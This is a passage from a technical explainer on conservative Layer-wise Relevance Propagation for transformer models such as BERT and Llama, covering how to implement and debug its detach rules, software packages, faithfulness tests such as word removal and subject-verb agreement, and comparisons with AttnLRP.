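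Llama models don't have this problem. They encode positions by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, and the AH-rule treats both as constants, so the word vectors are the whole input.

### From numbers to words

Multiplying gradient and embedding gives 768 numbers per token in the base version of BERT. Their plain sum, with signs, is the token's relevance.

BERT's tokenizer breaks rarer words into pieces. If it splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with relevances of 0.2, −1.4 and −0.3, the word's relevance is their sum, −1.5. Averaging the pieces gives −0.5, which is a third of the word's relevance and changes the map's total. Taking only the largest piece also changes the total. Summing gives words with many pieces more chances to collect a large score, but this reflects how the model received the word.

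BERT's tokenizer adds special tokens, a classification token at the start and a separator at the end, and both can receive relevance. In language models the first token can receive a great deal. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the package page for the LXT library, warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. The total should include these tokens. If a display omits them, the relevance of the visible words no longer adds up to the score, and the display should show how much is missing.

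Rescaling is the last step, after comparing the sum of the relevances with the output score. LXT's example scripts divide all the relevances by the largest absolute value before they draw the map. This makes it easier to choose colours, but the rescaled sum can no longer be compared with the output score, and a weak map looks as vivid as a strong one.

### Where the total still leaks

#### Biases

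In a linear layer, the bias $b_j$ absorbs the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the neuron's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues point out that only the rest reaches earlier layers, so the loss can build up from layer to layer. The bias can also increase the relevance passed back. If the inputs contribute 5 and the bias −4, then $z_j = 1$, and the inputs receive five units of relevance for every unit assigned to the neuron. A total above the output score therefore doesn't prove that the code has a bug.

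As a sanity check, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero and comparing the totals again. The totals should now agree. The model will predict poorly without its biases, but that doesn't matter for testing the code.

One can also measure the leak without changing the model. When all the edits are in place, the network is linear in its inputs and biases taken together, as long as the detached quantities stay fixed. Each bias then has a relevance of its own, the bias times its gradient, and

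$$f = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

In the small network from the first section, a bias of 1 left the inputs 2 units short of the output. The output's gradient with respect to that bias is 2, so the bias accounts for exactly the missing 2 units. In a real model the sum has to include LayerNorm's biases as well. If something is still missing after that, beyond rounding error, the cause is an activation function or a mistake in the code. (The check needs gradients for the model's parameters, which LXT's scripts switch off to save memory.)

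#### Activation functions

GELU multiplies its input by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Its value at 1 is 0.84. The gradient there is 1.08, so Gradient × Input gives 1.08, which is the growth by a factor of 1.29 mentioned in the previous section. In general, with $\varphi$ for the normal density:

$$x\cdot\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathrm{GELU}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x) + x^2\varphi(x)$$

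The extra term is largest at inputs of about 1.4 and −1.4, where it is 0.29. It is nearly zero for inputs above 4 or below −4, so almost all of the leak comes from neurons with inputs between those values.

The identity rule repairs this by passing a neuron's relevance through the activation unchanged. Arras and colleagues show that one can get it from a gradient too, by rewriting the activation as

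$$y = x\cdot\left[\frac{g(x)}{x}\right]_{\text{detach}}$$

At an input of 1, the bracket is the constant 0.84, so the gradient is 0.84 and Gradient × Input returns 0.84, which is the neuron's output. At an input of zero, the fraction is undefined, but GELU outputs zero there, so the code can return a constant zero without losing relevance.

BERT's standard classification head also has a tanh activation between the last layer and the logits. Tanh flattens for large inputs. For an input of 2, its output is 0.96, but Gradient × Input gives only 0.14, so about 15% of the relevance gets through. An implementation that repairs every GELU but overlooks this tanh can still lose most of the score at the first step, with the amount varying by channel. The identity rule works here as well.

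Arras and colleagues noted that early implementations, including the 2022 one by Ali and colleagues, lacked the identity rule. Relevance still passed through the feed-forward blocks, because Ali and colleagues used the rule equivalent to Gradient × Input in all layers that had no specific rule. "Conservative LRP" can therefore mean two slightly different computations, with or without the identity rule, and anyone publishing a map should state which one they used. There is little reason to leave the rule out of a new implementation, except to reproduce the 2022 results.

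Llama and similar models need one more edit. Their feed-forward blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, one of them after an activation. If both grow by 1%, the product grows by about 2%, so Gradient × Input doubles the relevance through the block. LXT halves the gradient at this product, which gives each factor half of the relevance. Detaching the activated factor, similar to the AH-rule, would also conserve the total relevance but would give a different map.

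### Making sure that the edits take effect

The hard part in practice is often finding where to put `detach`. The pseudocode stores the attention weights in a variable, but current code often computes the softmax and the weighted sum in a single optimised operation, so the weights never appear separately. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface*, from the documentation of the most widely used library of public transformer models, lists one such operation, SDPA, as the default. The library also has a plain version called "eager".

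Adding `detach` to the eager function has no effect if the model runs SDPA. The code runs without an error, and the map still uses the unmodified gradient in every attention head. Detaching the attention weights the model returns doesn't help either, because this doesn't change the calculation that produced the output.

The simplest solution is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and edit its attention function. The alternative is to keep the fast attention operation and detach the queries and keys before they enter it. Both approaches give the same gradient because the attention weights depend on the input only through the queries and keys.

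PyTorch's built-in LayerNorm is also a single operation, so one has to replace it with a version written out in steps. LayerNorm divides by N when computing the variance, but PyTorch's `var` function divides by N − 1 by default, and a sample in LXT's documentation keeps that default. With 768 channels, this changes a layer's output by less than 0.1%, but the edited model no longer exactly matches the original.

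Two tests catch most of these problems. The first checks that the logits before and after the edits agree up to rounding. It also catches a problem that Hugging Face describes. If one registers a custom attention function under a new name without a matching mask function, the library skips the mask, and a model may then attend to padding. The second test checks whether the query and key matrices have gradients after the backward pass. They have none if the attention weights are constant.

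The total itself also gives clues:

| Total relevance | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Near zero, though the score is not | A LayerNorm divisor still carries gradient |
| Opposite sign to the score | The backward pass started from the loss, or the edits are not active |
| Right sign, but off by an amount that varies between inputs | Biases, activations, or attention weights that still carry gradient |
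| Equal to the square of the score | The code multiplied by the score a second time |
| Growing with each repeated run | PyTorch is adding new gradients to old ones |

A negative total is fine when the score is also negative. A total equal to the square of the score comes from mixing two conventions. Code that applies LRP rules explicitly starts the backward pass with the score, while the version with `detach` starts with 1 and brings in the score through the final multiplication.

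To find the faulty layer, one can multiply activation by gradient at any point in the network and sum the products. The best places to do this are between blocks, where the skip connection has rejoined the main path. If blocks are numbered from the input and the total is correct after block 8 but wrong after block 7, the fault is in block 8.

These checks show whether the code implements the intended method, but not whether the relevance went to the right tokens. They are worth running before anyone tests the map on a model or on people.

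### Run times

Ali and colleagues timed several methods on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and averaged over all samples:

| Computation | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|
| Conservative LRP, both rules | 0.012 |
| Conservative LRP, AH-rule only | 0.014 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.017 |
| Prediction | 0.024 |

The full method is faster than Gradient × Input because `detach` removes branches from the backward pass. An explanation takes half as long as a prediction even though every gradient method needs a forward pass first, so the explanation times presumably exclude that pass. If so, a prediction and its map together took about 0.036 seconds.

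Writing out the LRP rules layer by layer is slower than using the gradient version. Arras and colleagues compared the two for AttnLRP on 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU. The gradient version was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base and about 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The gradient version also avoids dividing by $z_j$ in linear layers, so it doesn't need the stabiliser, which absorbs some relevance.

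For large models, memory is likely to be a tighter limit than time. LXT's tutorial suggests gradient checkpointing, which stores fewer intermediate values and recomputes the rest with a second forward pass. Hugging Face's library allows this only in training mode, where dropout is normally active. LXT sets dropout to zero automatically, but anyone who edits a model by hand has to do this themselves.

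### Software

Ali and colleagues released code, *Official Code Implementation of The Paper*, that consists of scripts and trained models for two film-review datasets. It is useful for reproducing their experiments but isn't a general tool.

LXT supports more models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Gemma 3 and Qwen. It replaces parts of a model's code before the model loads. LXT's developers consider this more future-proof than editing the source code by hand, because Hugging Face regularly updates its models. By default LXT computes AttnLRP, which divides relevance differently inside attention, so users have to request a conservative LRP map. The tutorial shows how to do this for GPT-2 with the `cp_LRP` option, but shows only the default for BERT. The developers tested version 2.1 with particular releases of PyTorch and Hugging Face's library, so it's sensible to install the same releases and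 repeat the tests above after any upgrade.

autoLRP, a 2026 package by Waleed Alasad, takes a different route. It leaves the model's code alone and applies the rules to PyTorch's record of the operations that the model ran. It writes fused attention out as ordinary operations, which removes the problem with SDPA, and it has a preset called `CPLRP` for the attention rule of Ali and colleagues. The package is young (version 0.2.0), so the total is worth checking here too.

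Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, includes a function called *Input X Gradient* that does the final multiplication of input by gradient but doesn't edit the model. It returns plain Gradient × Input on an unmodified transformer and conservative LRP once the edits are in place, though the user still has to sum over the embedding dimensions.

Companies should check the licences before choosing a program. LXT's package page describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use. autoLRP has the permissive MIT licence, but a licence for one program's code doesn't determine who may use a patented method.

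## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A useless map can satisfy conservation. Suppose a model gives the film review "slow but truly moving" a score of 4 for "positive", and a map assigns all 4 to "but" and nothing to the other words. The relevances add up to the score, even if "but" had no effect on it.

This map would also pass the check by Ali and colleagues, who compared the summed relevance with the output score. Gradient × Input failed that check. On film reviews, Rollout, A-Flow and GAE (the later method by Chefer's team), which all use attention weights, failed it too. The failures of Rollout and A-Flow are unsurprising, because these two methods combine attention weights across layers without using the output score.

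Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another method whose scores add up to the output minus a baseline. For reasonably flexible models, someone who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than guessing whether, for example, raising an input would raise the output, because many pairs of models share the same scores at an input but behave differently around it. The theorem does not cover LRP directly because LRP has no baseline. But LRP's scores were similarly misleading in the earlier LayerNorm example, where the LN-rule gave the third input −0.20 although raising that input raised the output.

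To find out whether a map picks out the right words, one therefore has to change the input and watch the model.

### Restoring and removing words

Ali and colleagues used two such tests. Both replace words with "UNK", the token BERT's tokenizer uses for text not in its vocabulary.

The activation test starts from a sentence of only "UNK" tokens and restores the original words one at a time, from highest to lowest relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the model's probability for the correct class after each step, and higher is better.

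The pruning test starts from the complete sentence and replaces words with "UNK", beginning with those whose relevance is smallest in absolute value. Each step records the squared difference between the model's logits and its original logits. The score is again the area under the curve, but here lower is better.

A very simple model scores the four-word review by adding a fixed contribution from each word: −1 for "slow", 0 for "but", 2 for "truly" and 3 for "moving". "UNK" contributes nothing, and a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. An accurate map gives each word its contribution. The arbitrary map gives 4 to "but" and 0 to the other three words, which we restore in sentence order.

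| Step | Accurate map: word restored | Probability of "positive" | Arbitrary map: word restored | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | moving | 0.95 | but | 0.50 |
| 2 | truly | 0.99 | slow | 0.27 |
| 3 | but | 0.99 | truly | 0.73 |
| 4 | slow | 0.98 | moving | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.88 | | 0.60 |

(The average stands in for the area under the curve.)

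Pruning by the accurate map removes "but", "slow", "truly" and "moving" in that order. The score starts at 4 and becomes 4, 5, 3 and 0, so the squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 16. Pruning by the arbitrary map removes "but" last, and the squared errors are 1, 1, 16 and 16. Including the starting point, where the error is 0, the average is 3.6 for the accurate map and 6.8 for the arbitrary one. The arbitrary map does worse on both tests, even though it satisfies conservation.

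Both tests use only the map's ranking of the words, though, so relevances of 40 for "moving", 2 for "truly", 0 for "but" and −1 for "slow" would get the same results as the accurate map. Pruning also ignores signs. Reversing every sign in the accurate map leaves its pruning error at 3.6 but lowers its activation score to 0.55.

Both tests keep the most relevant words in the sentence until the end, so they show whether those words are enough for the prediction, but not whether they are necessary. If a review contains "superb" and "brilliant" and either word alone is enough for the prediction, a map that marks only "superb" still scores well on the activation test. Removing "superb" first would reveal the problem, because the prediction would hardly change.

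Researchers call the two properties sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compares six measures and recommends these two. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a paper on an attribution method, reports results for removing the most relevant words first and for removing the least relevant first. Anyone who repeats the 2022 tests should also report results for both orders.

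### What the 2022 tests found

Ali and colleagues ran both tests on nine datasets, seven of them text. The text models started from the embeddings and tokenizer of a pretrained BERT, apparently without its other layers. Accuracy was 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. These are the results for the two:

| Order of words from | SST-2 activation | IMDB activation | SST-2 pruning error | IMDB pruning error |
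|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| AH-rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| LN-rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

The LN-rule produces nearly all of the activation gain on SST-2. Adding the AH-rule raises the score by 0.001, which means little because the tables have no error bars. On IMDB, the AH-rule alone does slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input. The AH-rule matters more for pruning. On SST-2, the LN-rule alone cuts the error from 2.10 to 1.78, and adding the AH-rule cuts it to 1.56.

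The AH-rule seems to depend on the LN-rule. Used alone, it made pruning worse on three of the nine datasets, but adding it to the LN-rule improved both measures on all nine, usually by a little. That consistency is better evidence for the AH-rule than any single difference in the table.

The oddest result was on handwritten digits, where Gradient × Input did worst on conservation but had an activation score of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for both conservative rules and 0.324 for a random order. A method can fail conservation badly and still rank the inputs about as well as one that satisfies it. So the case for conservation depends more on what the relevance values mean than on how well they rank the inputs.

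### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that they give the model reviews consisting mostly of "UNK", and no model is trained on such reviews. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example from SST-2, the excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words". A classifier assigns it a 99.1% probability of being positive, and Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing those three words with "UNK" lowers the probability to 71.7%. But replacing "the" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%, even though "words" is the only word left.

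On 35% of the SST-2 samples, BERT's predicted class never changed at any stage of the masking. Crothers and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for complete and masked samples. Their SST-2 samples averaged about 12 tokens, and masking two important tokens was enough to move a sample far from anything in the training data.

The starting point of the activation test can therefore be arbitrary. If a model gives a row of "UNK" tokens a 95% probability of being positive, the curve starts near the top for every positive review and near the bottom for every negative one, whichever map is being tested.

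The usual reply is that the comparison between methods is still fair because all of them are tested on the same model and the same odd inputs. Crothers and colleagues agree that the scores are meaningful for comparing explanations of one model, which is how Ali and colleagues used them, but they reject comparing scores across models. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa classified about equally well, but their faithfulness scores were 30.4 and 11.8.

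Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that if a single trained model's confidence drops when words are replaced, the replacement caused the drop. But they question what shaped the model's reaction. Suppose a model learns to classify single words, and a test then replaces each word with a mask token. The model gives the same output for the mask every time, and no training example influenced that output. It depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights, while readers expect an explanation to describe what the model learned.

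Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs too, by adding to each batch a copy with most of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also changed which of two explanation methods did better, LIME or Anchors. Both explain a prediction by running the model on many altered inputs. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping only the words that Anchors chose lowered an ordinary BERT's confidence by 11.9 points, compared with 20.0 for LIME. With the BERT also trained on incomplete inputs, LIME did better, with a drop of 27.1 points compared with 31.0 for Anchors.

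So a comparison on one model isn't completely reliable either. In the 2022 results, the full method came first in both tests on all nine datasets, each with its own model, and accidents of initialisation are unlikely to have favoured the same method every time. But all the text experiments used the "UNK" replacement, so it could have biased them all in the same way.

Researchers don't agree on what should replace a removed word. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) prefers "UNK" to deletion, because deleting a word moves its neighbours together and disturbs the attention between them more. It also argues against BERT's mask token, because the model has learned to fill it in with a suitable word. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens and measured how much accuracy fell with each of five replacements, which did not include "UNK". Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with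 blocking attention to the removed tokens. Zeroing embeddings was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token on SST-2.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages over deletion, blocked attention and the mask token instead of choosing one. When testing a new model, reporting each replacement separately is more informative because an average can hide a change in the ranking.

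Another option is ROAR, a test that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses for images. ROAR removes the highest-ranked features from the data and trains a new model on what is left. This avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but the new model may learn to use a different clue from the original. Its accuracy would then be little evidence of which clue the original used.

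### Tests that disagree

In the table of 2022 results, the activation and pruning tests disagree on two comparisons. On IMDB, GAE does far better than Rollout at activation but far worse at pruning. The AH-rule alone is also worse than Gradient × Input on one test and better on the other.

Rollout produces no negative scores, which may explain part of the first case. A word that counts against the correct class can rank high and be added back early in the activation test. Pruning uses only the absolute size of each score, so the missing signs do no harm there.

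*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found more generally that various faithfulness measures ranked attribution methods differently. The paper also scored the measures by how reliably they rate a real map above a random one. Comprehensiveness scored 0.394 on average and sufficiency 0.349. Versions that partially erase each word according to its importance scored 0.529 and 0.462 respectively. The 2022 tests rely on sufficiency, the weaker of the two properties by this standard.

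Every test of this kind can score a map unfairly when words act together. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises such tests on images for treating input features as if they acted separately. In the phrase "not bad", both words may support "positive", but only as a pair. Restoring "bad" first makes the review look negative, and restoring "not" first may do so too. The map's score then drops, even though no order of restoring single words could prevent it.

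A map can also do well on a pixel-removal test for the wrong reason. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by several of LRP's developers, reports a test that removed pixels from images in order of relevance. Following Integrated Gradients' ranking lowered the network's score fastest at first. In one picture of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, although the dog still looked almost intact. The ranking had apparently found pixels whose removal causes the network to fail, much as an adversarial attack would. The review reports that LRP did not have this problem.

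### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues avoided altering inputs by choosing a task in which grammar determines the relevant word. After "the keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". A map of the difference between the two logits should therefore highlight "keys".

Their sentences come from Wikipedia, and each has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" here. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would get the verb wrong. A program that analyses grammar marked the subjects, which left more than 28,000 sentences for each type of model.

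Arras and colleagues used two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, with 110 million to 3 billion parameters. The models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of cases, and the researchers evaluated only those cases. They compared conservative LRP, including the identity rule, with AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit, Gradient × Input and the plain gradient, which scores each token by the size of its gradient, so its scores have no sign.

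The simplest of their four measures is how often a word of the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
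| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The columns are not comparable across model families because the inputs differ. BERT's input is the whole sentence, about 30 tokens on average, while the input to GPT-2 and Llama is only the part before the verb, about 11. ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT.

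Conservative LRP beats Gradient × Input by a wide margin on all six models. On GPT-2 small, Gradient × Input does no better than random scores, although it did far better than a random order in the 2022 tests. These results strongly support the two rules (together with the identity rule), using larger models and a different kind of test than in 2022.

Conservative LRP has mixed results against the other methods. It beats AttnLRP on GPT-2 but loses to it on BERT, and loses clearly on Llama. On BERT base it also loses to the plain gradient, which is not conservative. But the gradient drops almost to chance on Llama, while conservative LRP never comes close to chance on this measure. Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain why the ranking depends so much on the model family. AttnLRP's own benchmarks favour AttnLRP.

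A second measure, which scores the highest-ranked subject token 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on, gives similar results. The third is the fraction of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. Conservative LRP has the best value on both GPT-2 models, the higher being 0.407 on GPT-2 XL. Most of the positive relevance therefore falls on other words, even though the subject often ranks near the top of the map.

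The last measure counts a token as correct if it has positive relevance inside the subject, or zero or negative relevance outside it. Conservative LRP scores between 0.23 and 0.45 on this measure, while random signs score 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is at fault. This is reasonable, because a word such as "many" can rightly support a plural verb without being the subject. But they drew this conclusion after seeing the results, and the low scores are a reason not to treat the sign of a single token's relevance as evidence that the model used or ignored that token.

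### Whether the model used the subject

The verb should agree with its subject, but a model can choose the right form using other words. In "these keys to the cabinet", "these" also shows that the subject is plural. BERT's input includes words after the verb, so a later "their" might help too. If a model relied on "these", a faithful map would highlight it and score lower. The test would then measure plausibility, much like a comparison with words that people highlighted.

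The test's design partly addresses this. The nouns between the subject and the verb rule out the easiest shortcut, and using only correct predictions removes cases in which the model clearly followed the wrong cue. The models' high accuracy also makes it likely that they use the subject in most sentences. None of this shows that they did so in a particular sentence, because a model with two options can guess correctly.

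The scores also depend heavily on the labels. An earlier study labelled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. It reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on the rank-based measure with GPT-2 small. With corrected labels, Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

They suggest getting firmer answers from artificial tasks, which allow more control over the available cues, and from models simple enough that their workings are known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* proposes linear regression as such a model, since its weights show directly what each input contributes. But success on a linear model may not carry over to a transformer, where attention and LayerNorm are the hard parts.

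For a particular sentence, one can also change individual words and rerun the model. Changing "keys" to "key" while leaving "these" in place, and then the reverse, shows which word the model's choice of verb depends on. The altered sentence is ungrammatical, but it is much closer to ordinary text than a row of "UNK" tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach because, once the question about a model is specific enough, repeated runs on changed inputs can answer it better than many attribution methods. A map is then most useful for suggesting which words to change.

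## Choosing between conservative LRP and later propagation rules

Under the AH-rule, a token that affects an attention head only by changing the attention weights gets no relevance from that head, however strongly the output depends on the token.

In the earlier two-token example, the tokens were 2 and 1, the query was 1, and the attention head's output was 1.73. If the query is 0 instead, both matching scores are 0, each token gets half of the attention, and the output is 1.50. Changing the query moves the output by 0.23, but the AH-rule gives the query zero relevance.

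In a real model, this rarely leaves a token with no relevance, because the token also supplies a value and sends information through the skip connection. But its score can be too low. For example, in a question that begins with "who", that word may do little except direct attention to names. A conservative LRP map would then mark the name and hardly mark "who".

### How AttnLRP divides relevance inside attention

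AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) propagates relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys, which requires one rule for products and another for softmax.

The product rule gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the product's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so all the factors are equally necessary and get the same value.

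In an attention head, the output is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum in proportion to their size, as in a linear layer, and then gives half of each term's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. With $c$ for the channels of the output vector, the attention weight receives

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_c \frac{p_{ij}\,v_{ic}}{2\,y_{jc}}\,R(y_{jc})$$

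The 2 in the denominator preserves the total. Without it, the weight and the value would each get the full relevance. Chefer and colleagues had to correct this doubling by rescaling.

The softmax rule then passes relevance from the attention weights to the matching scores. For one query position:

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i\sum_{i'} R(p_{i'})\Big)$$

This is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax alone, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the lost relevance by pointing out that softmax returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ inputs even when all the inputs are zero. They therefore treat part of the output as coming from a hidden bias and attribute the missing relevance to it.

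They also tried forcing the sum to hold, either by spreading the missing relevance evenly over the inputs or by passing relevance through the softmax unchanged. Both methods can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, the relevances in Llama 2 reached $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP and conservative LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

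A matching score is itself a product of a query and a key, so the product rule applies once more. These are the results for the two-token head:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| AH-rule | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

(Rows can miss their totals by 0.01 because of rounding.)

The softmax absorbs the other 0.77 units of the output. AttnLRP is therefore not conservative in the sense of the AH-rule, and its total relevance won't match the output score even in a model without biases. Anyone who switches a program from conservative LRP to AttnLRP can no longer check the code by comparing these two numbers, which is the most convenient check.

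The query now gets some relevance, but only a quarter of what Gradient × Input assigns, because the path back to it passes through two products that each halve the relevance. It can also get almost no relevance when it affects the output more. If the query is 10, the head puts over 99.99% of its attention on token 1 and outputs almost exactly 2. Setting the query to 0 would lower the output by 0.50, but AttnLRP gives the query a relevance of about 0.0001, because the softmax's gradient is close to zero at that point. Achtibat and colleagues describe this effect and note that relevance still reaches the values. Because of it, though, AttnLRP recovers a token's influence on attention mainly in heads that still divide their attention between tokens.

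The two methods agree on LayerNorm. Achtibat and colleagues start from a Taylor expansion at zero and arrive at the same treatment of the divisor as the LN-rule. The methods disagree about the AH-rule, which improved on Gradient × Input by less than the LN-rule did in the 2022 tests.

### What AttnLRP's benchmarks measure

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with conservative LRP, which they call CP-LRP, on language and image models. On most datasets, they removed tokens or pixels once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and recorded the model's logit. The score is the area between the two curves, here called the removal gap, and higher is better. For SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages, they instead counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer.

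| Model and data | Measure | Conservative LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Removal gap | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Removal gap | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Removal gap | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16, ImageNet | Removal gap | 6.97 | 7.17 |
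| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | Removal gap | 5.99 | 6.06 |

The last three are vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. On Llama 2 the standard errors are at most 0.13, so those differences are not noise. The SQuAD measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since it assumes the model relied only on the words in the answer. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and use the measure to identify a trend.

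Conservative LRP also lost some of its 2022 advantage over GAE, which combines attention with gradients. It scored slightly higher than GAE on IMDB (1.72 to 1.61), but GAE scored much higher on Wikipedia (9.79) and Mixtral (0.91).

The table suggests that the AH-rule is what holds conservative LRP back, but a further experiment shows that this is only partly true. Achtibat and colleagues started with conservative LRP and replaced its rules with AttnLRP's, one kind of layer at a time:

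| Rules taken from AttnLRP | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and feed-forward products | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| All, including routing | – | – | 0.96 |

About half of AttnLRP's gain on Llama 2 comes from the feed-forward blocks, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. Mixtral also has such products, as well as a routing layer that uses a softmax to choose which of several feed-forward blocks, called experts, process a token. Flan-T5 has neither, and AttnLRP gains very little on it.

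Ali and colleagues gave no rule for these layers in 2022, so the "conservative LRP" in the benchmark is an extension by Achtibat and colleagues, who treated the activated factor as a constant by analogy with the AH-rule. That is a fair guess at what the 2022 method would do. But the AH-rule is also compatible with halving the relevance at this product, as described in the section on computing a map, and the experiment didn't include that combination. I expect it to close part of the gap, which would make it the obvious baseline for a future comparison.

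The same detail may help explain why, on the subject-verb test, AttnLRP had its largest lead on Llama and trailed on GPT-2, which has no such product. It can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also led on BERT, which lacks one too.

On images, the rule for linear layers matters far more than the choice between the two methods. The figures above use the γ-rule, a variant of the basic LRP rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's value. This reduces the noise that builds up when relevance passes through many layers. On ViT-B-16, conservative LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. The strength of the extra weighting has to be tuned for each model. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax in vision transformers, as conservative LRP does, when speed is a priority.

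### Whether equal functions get equal maps

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) objects that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation.

Take the product $a\cdot b\cdot c$ with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 4$, so that the output is 24. A network can compute it as $(ab)c$ or as $a(bc)$, and equal splitting gives different results:

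| Order of multiplication | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab)c$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $a(bc)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In $(ab)c$, the factor $c$ takes part in one multiplication and keeps half of the relevance. The other two take part in two multiplications and keep a quarter each. Changing the brackets swaps the shares of $a$ and $c$, although the function is the same. (Treating all three as factors of a single product would give 8 to each, and the product rule allows this, but a program that applies it to one multiplication at a time won't do so.)

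To test this on a trained model, the researchers built two small networks with linear attention, which has no softmax and so lets one multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The networks had the same weights and classified about 85% of a set of handwritten digits correctly. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients passed the test perfectly.

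This objection carries limited weight for ordinary transformers, because the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order. The paper acknowledges that this prevents a direct test. All AttnLRP maps made with the same model and code also use the same order, so they remain comparable with each other. Invariance doesn't guarantee a good map either. In the same experiment, Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing pixels.

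#### Are the detach rules exposed too?

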